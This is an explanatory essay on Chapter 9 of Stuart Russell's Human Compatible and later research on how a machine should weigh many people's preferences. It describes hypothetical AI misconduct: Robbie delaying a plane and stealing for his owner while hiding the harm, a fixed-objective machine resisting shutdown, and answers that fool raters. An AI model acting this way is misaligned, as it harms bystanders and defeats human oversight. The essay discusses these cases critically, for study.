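# Chapter 9 of Stuart Russell's Human Compatible: the difficulties people pose for machines that learn their preferences

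## What problem does chapter 9 of Human Compatible take up?

*Human Compatible* (2019) is a book by Stuart Russell about how people can keep control of machines that are more intelligent than they are. Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. He proposes that engineers stop giving machines fixed goals and instead build machines that serve human preferences, start out unsure what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. For most of the book, he develops this proposal for one person and one robot. In Chapter 9, "Complications: Us" (pages 211 to 245), he considers what happens to the proposal when it has to work for the whole human race, whose members disagree, make mistakes, sometimes wish each other harm, and change their minds.

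### Fixed objectives and the three principles

Russell criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Route planners and chess programs work like this. The model works well if the objective is complete and correct, or if someone can switch the machine off and try again. Russell expects neither condition to hold for very capable machines. His everyday example is the program that picks what people see on social media. Its objective is to get clicks, and one way to get more is to make users' views more extreme, since people with extreme views click more predictably. How far real feeds work this way is an empirical question, but his argument does not depend on the answer. A machine with a fixed objective also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once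 it is off.

In place of the standard model he puts three principles, which he means as a guide for researchers and not as laws for a machine to look up:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine does not know what those preferences are.
3. Evidence about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

Russell uses the word "preference" in an unusually wide sense. If you could watch two films, each showing in full detail a life you might go on to lead, and each so vivid that watching it was like living it, you could say which life you preferred, or that you didn't mind. For Russell, a preference is a ranking of that kind. It covers whole futures, including what happens to other people in them. Ordering a pizza is at most evidence of a preference. Nobody can run the test, but it defines what the machine has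 to predict.

Utility is a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an outcome. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli noticed in the eighteenth century that it differs from money. Russell offers a choice between a certain $10 million and a 1 percent chance of slightly more than $1 billion. The gamble pays a dollar more on average, but most people would still take the $10 million. Russell asked his graduate students what chance of the billion would make them give up the $10 million, and they said about 50 percent. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and $10 million has a utility of 1, students who are indifferent at even odds must give the billion a utility of 2, so a hundred times the money is worth only twice as much to them. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if to maximise expected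 utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

### Harriet and Robbie

Russell models a person and a machine under the three principles as an assistance game. Harriet, the person, knows her own utility, and Robbie, the robot, must maximise it without knowing it at the start.

Suppose Robbie has found Harriet an expensive hotel. As far as he can tell, the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with every value equally likely, so the average is +10. Dropping the plan is worth 0. If those were his only options, he should book. But he can also explain the plan and let Harriet stop him. With a 40 percent chance, she dislikes it and switches him off, for a value of 0. With a 60 percent chance, she lets him go ahead, for an average value of 30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4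 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18, which beats booking at once. The gain comes entirely from Robbie's uncertainty, because he would learn nothing by asking if he already knew what the hotel was worth to her. Russell reports a general proof that a robot prefers to let Harriet switch it off unless it is certain that it is about to do what she would do herself.

Harriet can also choose her actions to show Robbie what she prefers. In another of Russell's games, she makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each while Robbie watches. He then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Her values for one paperclip and one staple add up to a dollar, but Robbie does not know the split. Suppose a paperclip is worth 45 cents to her and a staple 55. On her own, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. With Robbie watching, two staples would lead him to make 90 more, for a total of $50.60. One of each is worth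 only $1.00, but it leads him to make 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. So she gives up ten cents to let Robbie know that she is close to indifferent. She would switch to two staples if a paperclip were worth less than about 44.6 cents, the point at which 92 staples are worth exactly $51.

Both games assume that Harriet knows what she wants and acts on it. Russell compares this rational human to the perfectly rigid beam in engineering textbooks, and adds that real people are probably much further from the ideal than real beams.

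### Why one Harriet is not enough

Chapter 9 drops the simplifications. People differ and their wishes conflict, so a machine that serves many people has to make trade-offs between them. Owners will want their robots to put them first, and some people enjoy the misfortunes of others. People also act against their own interests, often do not know what they would like, and change what they want over time, partly because of the machines around them.

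Russell begins with the fact that people differ, which he calls probably the easiest of these issues. A common worry is whose values should go into the machine, since cultures and individuals have very different ones. He answers that nobody's should. A robot in a vegetarian household learns to predict what vegetarians want to eat, and it cooks them no meat because its only objective is to satisfy their preferences. It does not become a vegetarian itself. If the meat-eaters next door borrow it for a dinner party, it cooks meat for them, much as a restaurant chef cooks what her customers want. A machine that studies bad people does not become bad either, just as criminologists do not become criminals by studying them.

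In principle, machines could hold eight billion models of preference, one for each person alive. Russell points out that Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles when he wrote. A robot seldom has to start from nothing, because machines can share what they learn and people have a great deal in common. Russell imagines domestic robots arriving in Berkeley with a broad prior belief (the probabilities they assign before meeting their owners), perhaps tailored by the maker to the American market. The robots find that members of the local Green Party are far more likely than the average American to be vegetarian and to compost. A new robot in a Green household can then adjust its expectations at once.

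An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose one household in twenty is vegetarian, so the odds are 1 to 19, and vegetarian households are eight times as likely as others to belong to the Greens. When the robot learns that a household belongs, it raises the odds to 8 to 19, or about 30 percent. Then it finds a steak in the fridge, which is fifty times less likely in a vegetarian home. The odds fall to 8 to 950, which is under 1 percent. Russell allows that some Greens in Berkeley may eat whale and drive monster trucks. The robot can learn this about them too, though it may serve them a few vegetarian dinners first.

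A machine that assigns a preference a prior probability of zero can never learn that someone holds it, because zero times anything is zero. Russell's example is a robot that is certain Harriet values paperclips at between 25 and 75 cents, when she actually values them at 12. More evidence only makes the robot more confident that the value is 25. The eight billion models can therefore be only as varied as the possibilities their makers allowed for. Russell advises never ruling out a preference in advance, but he admits that this is hard when nobody can list everything people might care about.

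### "Putting values" in machines

Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of the magazine Noema, reports Russell's defence of this position in his Noema article *Human-Compatible AI*. Gardels had written that talk of aligning AI with human values faces the problem that people don't universally agree on what those values are. Russell replied that nobody he knew of in the field planned to put a single set of values into a machine. He uses "value" in a technical sense to mean roughly utility, the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise", and prefers to speak of preferences to avoid the moral overtones. He added that a simple AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities already respects plurality. If its action affects only Chinese people, its choice will reflect their supposed communitarianism, and if it affects only Americans, their supposed individualism. If it affects both, there will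 have to be trade-offs, whether an AI system, the UN or God makes the choice.

Predicting people's preferences only half answers the question of whose values to put in the machine. The machine no longer needs tastes or a creed of its own, but the predictions don't determine what it should do when people's preferences conflict. Suppose Alice and Bob share a kitchen with a robot that predicts both their preferences perfectly. A steak dinner is worth +5 to Bob and −6 to Alice, who cannot bear the smell. If the robot adds up utilities, Bob gets no steak. If it lets each person decide what is on their own plate, he gets steak. If it has them take turns, he gets steak every other night. No further fact about Alice's or Bob's preferences between dinners settles which rule is right.

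In Noema, Russell illustrates his point with one of these rules, the sum. People's differences then enter only as inputs, and the same rule applies to everyone, including people whose moral views forbid adding up lives in this way. Russell partly answers this objection in chapter 9 by saying that such people are unhappy when someone breaks their rule, and that their unhappiness counts too. But it counts only as one more number in the sum. He also told Gardels that a person's right to life trumps another person's religious belief that requires killing them, "every time", and that this limits the weight a machine might give to such beliefs. A plain sum doesn't guarantee that limit, since enough believers with strong enough wishes could outweigh one victim, so someone has to add the limit as a moral judgement.

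The first principle tells machines to serve human preferences, so animals count only as far as people care about them. Russell defends this choice. He treats the fact that people have different preferences as the easy problem, because he separates it from disagreement about what to do. He does not claim that predicting preferences settles conflicts between people, and he turns to trade-offs in the next part of the chapter.

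### Assistance games since 2019

AI companies have mostly used a different approach. They first train a language model to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and finally train it on human feedback. In that last step, people compare answers, a second program learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second program scores highly. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-authored, describes this sequence as the dominant way of training general AI assistants.

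Training on human feedback also takes its information from human behaviour, as the third principle requires, but unlike an assistance game, it rewards the machine for high ratings. A bad answer that fools the rater scores as well as a good one, and because people usually rate one reply at a time, a confident guess can score higher than a clarifying question. Suppose Harriet asks for a hotel in Springfield without saying which Springfield she means. An assistant rewarded for ratings may do best to pick the most likely town and write a polished answer. In an assistance game, the score depends on whether Harriet ends up in the right town, so the assistant has a reason to ask. Training on human feedback also usually fits one scoring program to many people's ratings, rather than a separate model to each of eight billion people.

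For years researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings with fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. A person sees the blueprint of a house and starts building, and the assistant has to help without seeing the blueprint. The pair gains a point for each correct block and loses a point for each wrong one. A standard learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training were wrong. The new method, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict the goal and the person's next actions, and uses those predictions to plan. With a simulated partner, it built about a quarter of the house. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitation. When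 a player broke one misplaced block, AssistanceZero would often remove the others like it.

This is good evidence that the games can be solved at a scale many had considered infeasible. It is weaker evidence against training on human feedback, because the team compared their assistant only with a model from the imitation stage, which comes before the ratings. The players also had a blueprint on the screen, which made them about as close to the ideal Harriet as real people get.

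Work in 2026 has moved towards language. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model assistant that lists what a user might mean, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks it only if the expected benefit outweighs the bother to the user. This is the hotel calculation with Harriet's time taken into account. In household planning tasks with simulated users, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences, against 44 percent for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

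*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell also co-authored, gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the person and assistant together earn at least about 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless two classes of computational problem that most experts believe are different turn out to be the same. The guarantee allows the person's preferences to vary from round to round, but only on a schedule fixed before play begins. The paper proves fundamental limits on learning how to help when preferences can respond to what has happened in the game.

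A rival approach does not use goals at all. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that fills in only the predictable stretches of a program and leaves the design decisions to the programmer, on the theory that having more options benefits people whatever they want. The idea also fits Russell's framework. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell lists a result on assistance games showing that a robot with no knowledge of a person's preferences will still act to widen that person's choices.

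In all three sets of experiments, an assistant helps one user at a time, so different people's wishes never conflict. Russell has not claimed that the harder problems are solved. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a short restatement of the three principles, he names two particularly important open questions: how a machine should decide when its actions affect several people, and how it should act for someone whose preferences change. The 2022 essay also raises both questions. For the second, Russell asks whether the machine should help the Harriet of 2022, the Harriet of 2035, or some average of the two.

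## How should a machine weigh the preferences of many people?

Russell proposes that the machine should give everyone's preferences equal weight and choose whatever makes their total satisfaction largest. In *Human Compatible* he calls this answer plausible and admits that he has not read most of the vast literature on the question. His case for it starts with consequentialism, the view that one should judge a choice by its expected consequences.

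### Consequences and rights

People in other ethical traditions judge an act by whether it follows a moral rule, or by what it shows about the character of the person acting. Russell thinks neither test is much use for designing machines, because people build machines to bring about consequences. Without evidence that machines are self-aware, he sees little sense in building a virtuous one whose actions turn out badly for humanity. Rules can still be useful shortcuts. A chess program wins more often with a catalogue of standard openings than by working out every move itself, and a machine in the real world may likewise do better with moral rules than by calculating each case from scratch. Consequences also include how a result comes about. If Harriet wants to climb Everest, a sensible consequentialist robot checks her equipment and accepts the risk that she may die, rather than setting her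 down on the summit.

The machine then needs a way to value consequences for several people at once. The eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted to maximise the sum of happiness, and later utilitarians gave extra weight to intellectual pleasures or the contemplation of beauty. Russell sees no need for philosophers, let alone AI researchers, to settle what is good for people. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who held that the ultimate test of what is good for someone is what that person wants. This view, called preference utilitarianism, closely fits Russell's first principle.

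Russell also claims that it is incoherent to object to consequentialism on the grounds that it would have undesirable consequences, because a terrible result would mean that someone had misapplied it. He is right about one kind of objection. If a critic complains that a machine that lies whenever a lie helps would destroy trust and leave everyone worse off, a consequentialist can agree and tell the machine not to lie. But many critics object, coherently, that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better consequences overall.

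The usual example is a surgeon with five patients who will die without new organs, and a healthy visitor whose organs would save them all. Killing the visitor would save five lives and end one. Russell replies that a policy of taking organs without permission would make life intolerably insecure for everyone, so a utilitarian wouldn't even consider it. That is a good answer to the policy, but it doesn't cover a surgeon who kills once, in secret, and is never found out. Nobody would feel less secure because of a killing they didn't know about, so by a utilitarian count killing the visitor is again the better choice. A utilitarian can reply that no real surgeon can count on secrecy, and that surgeons who never kill patients do better in the long run than surgeons who decide case by case. This reply is less reassuring for machines, since Russell himself warns that a capable robot could learn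 to break rules undetectably. It also makes the wrongness of the killing depend on the risk of discovery, whereas the critics object to what the surgeon does to the visitor.

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, makes this point against Russell by name. He asks why one shouldn't feed a few Christians to the lions if enough Romans would enjoy it. If a Christian's wish to live counts for 10,000 and each spectator's pleasure counts for 1, 10,001 spectators are enough to outweigh that wish. Harsanyi would leave malicious pleasures out of the sum, but this doesn't help with the transplant case, where the five patients wish nobody harm. Tasioulas adds that preferences can rest on prejudice or false information, or can be adaptations to oppression. He also complains that Russell barely acknowledges how contested preference utilitarianism is. That is a little unfair,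 since Russell spends several pages on objections, but the two that Russell treats as most important are both about how to do the sum.

Immanuel Kant held that people can act out of respect for moral law as well as to get what they want, and that their rights rest on this capacity. Wright (2023) argues in *Humanity Compatible* that Russell's machines would fail to respect this capacity. In her example, a patient refuses a treatment because she fears the pain, though she knows it would be good for her overall. A machine that serves her preferences over whole lives may conclude that she really wants the treatment, and force or manipulate her into it. If she strongly objects to manipulation, the machine will take that into account, but Wright thinks it would still treat her at best like a child who won't take her medicine. A Kantian machine would put respecting her refusal ahead of helping with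 her fear.

On the same view, the secret transplant is wrong because the surgeon uses the visitor as a mere means to save other people. Russell's Everest example shows that he can give weight to people's wish to run their own lives, but strong enough considerations on the other side will still outweigh that wish.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi also offered an argument for adding utilities up that does not start from any view about happiness. His social aggregation theorem of 1955, with a machine as the decision-maker, has four premises:

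1. Each person's preferences meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
2. The machine's preferences meet them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the machine.
4. Everyone has the same beliefs about how likely each outcome is. (Russell points out that Harsanyi left this one unstated.)

It follows that the machine must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, *w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub> + …, with fixed weights. The premises don't require the weights to be equal. Harsanyi argued for equal weights separately, on the grounds that an impartial judge should imagine having the same chance of being anyone.

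The premises rule out, for example, a machine that scores each option by the utility of whoever does worse. Suppose one option gives Alice a utility of 1 and Bob 0, and another gives Alice 0 and Bob 1. The machine scores both options 0. It must also score a coin toss between them 0, because it values a gamble at the average of its outcomes. Now add an option that gives each of them 0.5 for certain, which scores 0.5. Alice and Bob are each indifferent between this option and the coin toss, so the machine should be too, yet it scores one at 0.5 and the other at 0. A weighted sum avoids this contradiction because it always gives equal scores to options between which everyone is indifferent.

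The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that the utilities the theorem adds up represent choices among gambles and need not measure amounts of welfare. Judging by the gambles they would accept, Russell's students gave a billion dollars twice the utility of $10 million. They might choose this way because a billion would make their lives twice as good as $10 million would, or because it would make their lives five times as good but they hate taking risks. Their choices fit both explanations. If the utilities don't measure welfare, a theorem about summing them does not establish utilitarianism, which is about welfare.

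Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She denies that "well-being" has a precise quantitative meaning of its own that the utilities could fail to match. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that he and Sen ignored a relevant feature of expected utility theory, but he does not think it rescues Harsanyi's conclusion. Russell can avoid part of the dispute, since he wants machines to satisfy preferences, whatever their relation to welfare. He would still have to explain why a person's taste for risk should affect how much they get.

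Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967 that the theorem ignores fair chances. Suppose Robbie has one dose of a medicine that Alice and Bob need equally. Giving it to Alice, giving it to Bob and tossing a coin all have the same expected total, so the machine must be indifferent between them. Most people would toss the coin. A defender of adding up preferences can reply that people care about fair treatment, and that a future in which Bob had a fair chance is better for him than one in which he had none. Russell's account allows this because it treats preferences as rankings of whole futures. But fairness then matters only as much as Alice and Bob care about it, so Robbie has no reason to toss a coin if neither of them does.

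### People with different beliefs

Harsanyi's fourth premise is false for almost any two people. In Russell's example, Robbie is looking after two children. Alice wants to go to the movies and is sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. Robbie can make both children happy by promising the movies if it rains and the beach if it doesn't, because each child expects to get their choice.

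Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give a numerical example of such a bet. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever turns out to be right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet. No fixed weights can produce this policy, because once the robot has seen the cake, it gives all of it to one person only if that person's weight is more than two thirds of the total, and this can't be true of both Alice and Bob.

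The weights therefore have to change, and Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) work out how in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. They look for Pareto optimal policies, where no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another, judged by each person's own initial beliefs. Under any such policy, the machine multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the machine then observes.

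Suppose Alice gives rain a probability of 90 percent, Bob gives it 10 percent, and their weights start at 0.5 each. If it rains, Robbie multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to rain, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives Alice 0.9 and Bob 0.1. The weights stay there until Robbie observes something else that the two had predicted differently. That evening, Robbie picks a film. Alice's favourite is worth 1 to her and nothing to Bob, while Bob's is worth 5 to him and nothing to Alice. With equal weights, Robbie would have chosen Bob's film. Now he compares 0.9 × 1 with 0.1 × 5 and chooses Alice's, because Bob was wrong about the weather.

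Bob would agree to this because, beforehand, he was 90 percent sure that he would be the one to gain. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, has weightier cases in mind, such as two countries that might share one powerful AI system instead of racing to build rival ones. Each side is more likely to accept sharing if it expects to benefit from the terms. But a side that later finds itself losing may want to leave. Desai and colleagues ran a simulation with two owners who wanted a machine to reach different goals and disagreed about whether its moves ever failed. The machine set off towards the second owner's goal. After eight moves had succeeded in a row, it turned towards the first owner's, and the second owner's expected reward fell sharply.

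Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that a shared preference has no moral authority if people hold it for conflicting reasons. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident of winning. Alice and Bob likewise agree on the cake bet only because they disagree about the colour, and at least one of them must be badly wrong. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* proposes that society should respect unanimous choices only where they involve identical beliefs, which allows society to average people's beliefs as well as their utilities. A robot that did this would treat red and green as equally likely, value the bet at 15 for each person, and split the cake.

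Mongin's objection seems stronger the more people and matters the bet affects. Two adults may gamble for a cake, but a machine that served everyone would keep taking influence away from people with false beliefs, including people who never had access to good information, and would do so on matters where their beliefs were irrelevant. Russell himself calls the formula "inegalitarian-sounding". The result also assumes that people know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but Robbie could often settle the children's disagreement by showing them a weather forecast.

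### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Even when people have identical beliefs, a machine can add up their utilities only if the utilities are on the same scale. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1871 that no such scale exists, since one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another without anyone being able to tell. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, held that comparing utilities between people has no meaning. Russell gives the example of Alice, who might value a pinprick and a lollipop at −1 and +1, or at −1,000 and +1,000. Either way, she will give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick, so her choices don't reveal which scale is correct.

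Suppose plan X gives Alice a utility of 1 and Bob 0, while plan Y gives Alice 0 and Bob 0.6. The totals are 1 and 0.6, so the machine picks X. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten raises Y's total to 6, so the machine picks Y, although Bob would make the same choices as before. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help, because a weight of 10 on Bob's old numbers has the same effect as a weight of 1 on his new ones.

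Russell is much less pessimistic than Jevons and Arrow. He suspects that people's scales differ, but typically not by very large factors, and that machines can start with broad assumptions and learn more over time. One option is to assign everyone the same scale, for instance with 0 for immediate death and 1 for a maximally happy life. Another is to look at the brain. If Alice and Bob both smile, smack their lips and show the same neural response to a lollipop, it seems odd to insist that one enjoys it a million times more. A third is to use time as a common measure and ask how many extra minutes in an airport lounge a lollipop is worth to each of them.

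These answers make the extreme cases hard to believe, but they help less with close ones. In the example above, the choice changes once Bob's scale is 1.67 times Alice's, and nobody can read a brain scan that finely. Waiting times are also ambiguous. If Alice would wait ten minutes for a lollipop and Bob only one, she may like lollipops more or he may hate waiting more, and watching more of their choices won't show which. People have to give the machine an assumption about how brains or waiting times relate to feelings.

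Even if a machine could compare how strongly different people feel, the philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974, adding up their preferences would still go wrong if there were a "utility monster", someone whose pleasures and pains are many times more intense than other people's. If each meal is worth 100 to him and 1 to anyone else, a machine that maximizes the total should give him everybody's dinner. Russell doesn't think we can dismiss the problem by saying no such people exist, since humans are utility monsters compared with rats, and we give little weight to rats' preferences in public policy. Putting everyone on the same 0-to-1 scale would limit the monster's influence, but measuring how much people feel can't justify the decision to treat them as equals regardless of those feelings.

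All of this assumes a fixed population, where the largest total is also the largest average. The two can differ when a decision affects how many people will exist, as climate policy may. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that, on utilitarian principles, a world with twice as many people, each very slightly less happy, is a better one. If this step is repeated often enough, the best world is a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximising the average instead can favour a tiny population of extremely happy people. Russell suspects that some fundamental axioms are missing, like those von Neumann and Morgenstern found for individual choice. His notes point to a paper by Peter Eckersley on impossibility theorems, which prove that some sets of attractive axioms cannot all be satisfied together. The solution may therefore require giving up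 an axiom that people like, as well as finding new ones. Russell wants an answer before anyone entrusts such decisions to machines.

### Learning from people who disagree

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a later paper that Russell co-wrote, extends the assistance game to several people and examines how a machine would get the preferences it is supposed to add up. When Harriet is the only person, she and Robbie want the same thing, so she has every reason to inform him. But if Robbie serves several people, he wants the largest total utility while each person wants their own, so a person can sometimes gain by misleading him.

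Suppose a robot sets a shared office to the average of the temperatures people choose for themselves. Alice likes 18 degrees and Bob likes 22. If both are honest, they get 20, but Bob can get 22 by acting as though he likes 26. Fickinger and colleagues show that a widely used family of learning methods is vulnerable to this kind of exaggeration, and that a computer can find the best lie quickly. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that the problem has no general solution. Any rule under which nobody ever gains by lying either allows only two possible outcomes, lets one person decide, or picks at random between rules of these kinds.

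They get around the theorem by having the machine learn from actions that matter to the people who perform them. If Bob has to work at 26 degrees while the robot watches, he suffers from his own exaggeration. When people care enough about the direct results of what they do, honesty is best for everyone. In a vote with three people and three options, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation falls from a third to a ninth when voters care as much about their own action as about the result. Training on human feedback lacks this protection, since a rater loses nothing by exaggerating.

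In the 2024 position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Vincent Conitzer, Russell and others argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions, to combine feedback from people who disagree. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang describe the single scoring program in standard training as a model of a "mythical user" and examine how well it serves real users on average.

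In an invented case, 60 percent of users slightly prefer answer A to answer B. A is worth 0.6 to them and B is worth 0.5. To the other 40 percent, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60 percent of comparisons and the model learns to give A, even though its average utility is 0.36 and B's is 0.70. Inconsistent raters would help. If the first group picked A only 62 percent of the time and the second group still always picked B, A would win just 37 percent of comparisons and the model would learn to give B.

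Gölz and colleagues use a number, β, to represent how reliably people pick the answer they prefer. When β is large and each person makes one comparison, any method can fall short of the best average utility by a factor of about β/2 in the worst case. Standard training can fall short by about twice that factor. When developers also keep the model close to its original version, as they usually do, the shortfall can grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on how they choose the pairs to compare. An alternative called Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, keeps the worst-case factor to about β/2.

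A method can serve people well on average and still serve one group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to many overlapping groups at once by letting the model answer different people differently. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. With Nash learning, the worst-served group would have got 28 percent more utility from the single mix of coffees that was best for it. With the new method, the gap was 8 percent. This is a small step towards Russell's separate model for each person, but it doesn't solve Jevons's problem, because both papers assume that everyone's utilities lie on a common scale from 0 to 1.

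### Agreed norms in place of a sum

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, would give up maximizing the sum of people's utilities as a goal. They doubt that these utilities are comparable enough to add, and they argue that no computer could work out the best plan for all of humanity. They also think that no company or government with a realistic chance of building an impartially benevolent machine has an incentive to do so, and that trying would concentrate enormous power. They propose instead many AI systems, each following norms for its role that the people affected have negotiated and that nobody could reasonably reject. For example, a self-driving car would keep to the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would serve its user without harming others.

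This proposal handles the transplant case easily, because no visitor would accept a norm that let surgeons kill him for his organs. It also requires people to agree on much less than a scale for comparing everyone's gains and losses would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that people may still fail to agree. They suggest that each party can run its own system if it barely affects outsiders, and that developers could otherwise use norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. But predicting what people would agree to requires predicting what they want and how much they would give up for it, which brings back much of what the proposal was meant to avoid. Some norms also have to contain a trade-off. People at a hospital could quickly agree that its AI must never kill a patient for his organs, but they would find it harder to agree on who gets the last ventilator. Any rule for that would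 have to put one patient's claim ahead of another's.

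## Should an owner's wishes count for more, and cruel wishes not at all?

If Robbie gives everyone's preferences equal weight, Harriet's wishes count no more than a stranger's, even though she paid for him, and cruel wishes count as much as kind ones. Russell thinks owners will need some special claim on their robots, and that designers may reasonably ignore wishes to see other people suffer.

### Robots that serve only their owners

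The simplest way for a machine to deal with many people is to ignore everyone except its owner. Russell calls this loyal AI and illustrates its consequences with a story in *Human Compatible*. Harriet has agreed to meet the secretary-general on the evening of her twentieth wedding anniversary, despite a warning from her robot, Robbie, that the two clash. Robbie resolves the conflict by arranging a computer malfunction that will delay the secretary-general's plane.

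If Harriet cares about other people, Robbie would never do this, since he serves her preferences and she would hate it. If she doesn't care, nothing in her preferences stops him, and he may steal from online bank accounts for her as well. If she is a sadist, he will look for ways to hurt people and tell her about the harm so that she can enjoy it.

Strict liability, one proposed remedy, would make Harriet or the manufacturer pay for any harm Robbie does, just as a dog's owner in most American states pays if the dog bites a child. Russell objects that a loyal robot would make sure nobody found out. Suppose the delay is worth 3 to Harriet and the penalty is 60. Robbie has a reason to leave the plane alone only if the chance of getting caught is above 5 percent. If he can cut that chance to 1 percent, only a penalty above 300 will deter him. Russell's conclusion that strict liability doesn't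 work is too strong, since it would still deter harms that are easy to trace, but a more capable robot will leave fewer of those.

A loyal robot can also do a lot of damage without breaking any law. Russell imagines Robbie cutting in line at the supermarket, then walking past a man having a heart attack because Harriet's ice cream might melt. Legislators would have to pass hundreds of new laws a day to close the loopholes such machines found. People mostly don't exploit loopholes, either because they understand the moral point of a law or because they aren't clever enough to get round it. Russell therefore thinks loyal AI can work only if the robot also gives some weight to other people's preferences.

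### The Somalia problem

A robot that considers everyone equally has the opposite defect, which Russell calls the Somalia problem. In his example, Harriet comes home very hungry after missing lunch and asks Robbie for dinner. Robbie replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently and that he is leaving to help them. Nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one, and it would help no one.

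He offers several tentative repairs. One is to give Robbie some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid for him. Suppose Robbie multiplies Harriet's utility by a fixed weight and adds it to everyone else's. If he stays to cook, she gains 2 and strangers lose help worth 50, so he stays only if her weight is above 25. If he delays the plane, she gains 3 and other people lose 60, so he delays it if her weight is above 20. No single weight will both keep him at home and stop him from delaying the plane. If other people lost 90 from the delay instead, any weight between 25 and 30 would do. But a weight this large has unpleasant effects elsewhere. At 26, Robbie would make 25 people in a supermarket each wait an extra minute to save Harriet one minute. Tying the weight to the price would also let people who bought more expensive robots impose larger losses on everyone else.

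Russell also suggests that society could compensate owners when it wants their robots to help other people. In the example, Harriet loses 2 and strangers gain 50, so the gain is more than enough to compensate her. The strangers probably can't pay, though, so a government or charity would have to. Finally, robots could coordinate so that they don't all go to Somalia at once. Once enough of them have gone, another would do more good by staying to cook dinner. This helps if robots are plentiful compared with the people who need them, but the first robots sold would still have to leave.

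A rule against harming other people for the owner's benefit would work better in both of Russell's stories. Robbie could stay and cook, because failing to help strangers doesn't break the rule, but he couldn't delay the plane. Russell accepts moral rules as shortcuts. He quotes John Stuart Mill, who pointed out that sailors go to sea with the Nautical Almanac already calculated, and thought people should likewise settle the common questions of right and wrong in advance.

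But Mill's comparison only partly supports the rule. Sailors use an almanac because they don't have time to do the astronomy at sea, whereas Robbie may be able to work out that leaving for Somalia would do more good tonight. The better reason for the rule is that people will buy robots that follow it, and the world is better with those robots than with none. This is still an argument from consequences, but the designer makes it before selling the robot, and the robot doesn't reconsider it with each decision.

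The rule also has to be combined with weights, since on its own it would let Robbie walk past the man having a heart attack. If Robbie followed the rule and gave Harriet a weight of 26, he would stop, because the man's life matters far more than 26 times as much as her ice cream. But by the same calculation, he would go to Somalia if he could save a life there just as surely. Coordination helps here because another robot can often go to Somalia in Robbie's place, while he may be the only one who can help the man on the pavement.

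### Later proposals for loyal and law-abiding machines

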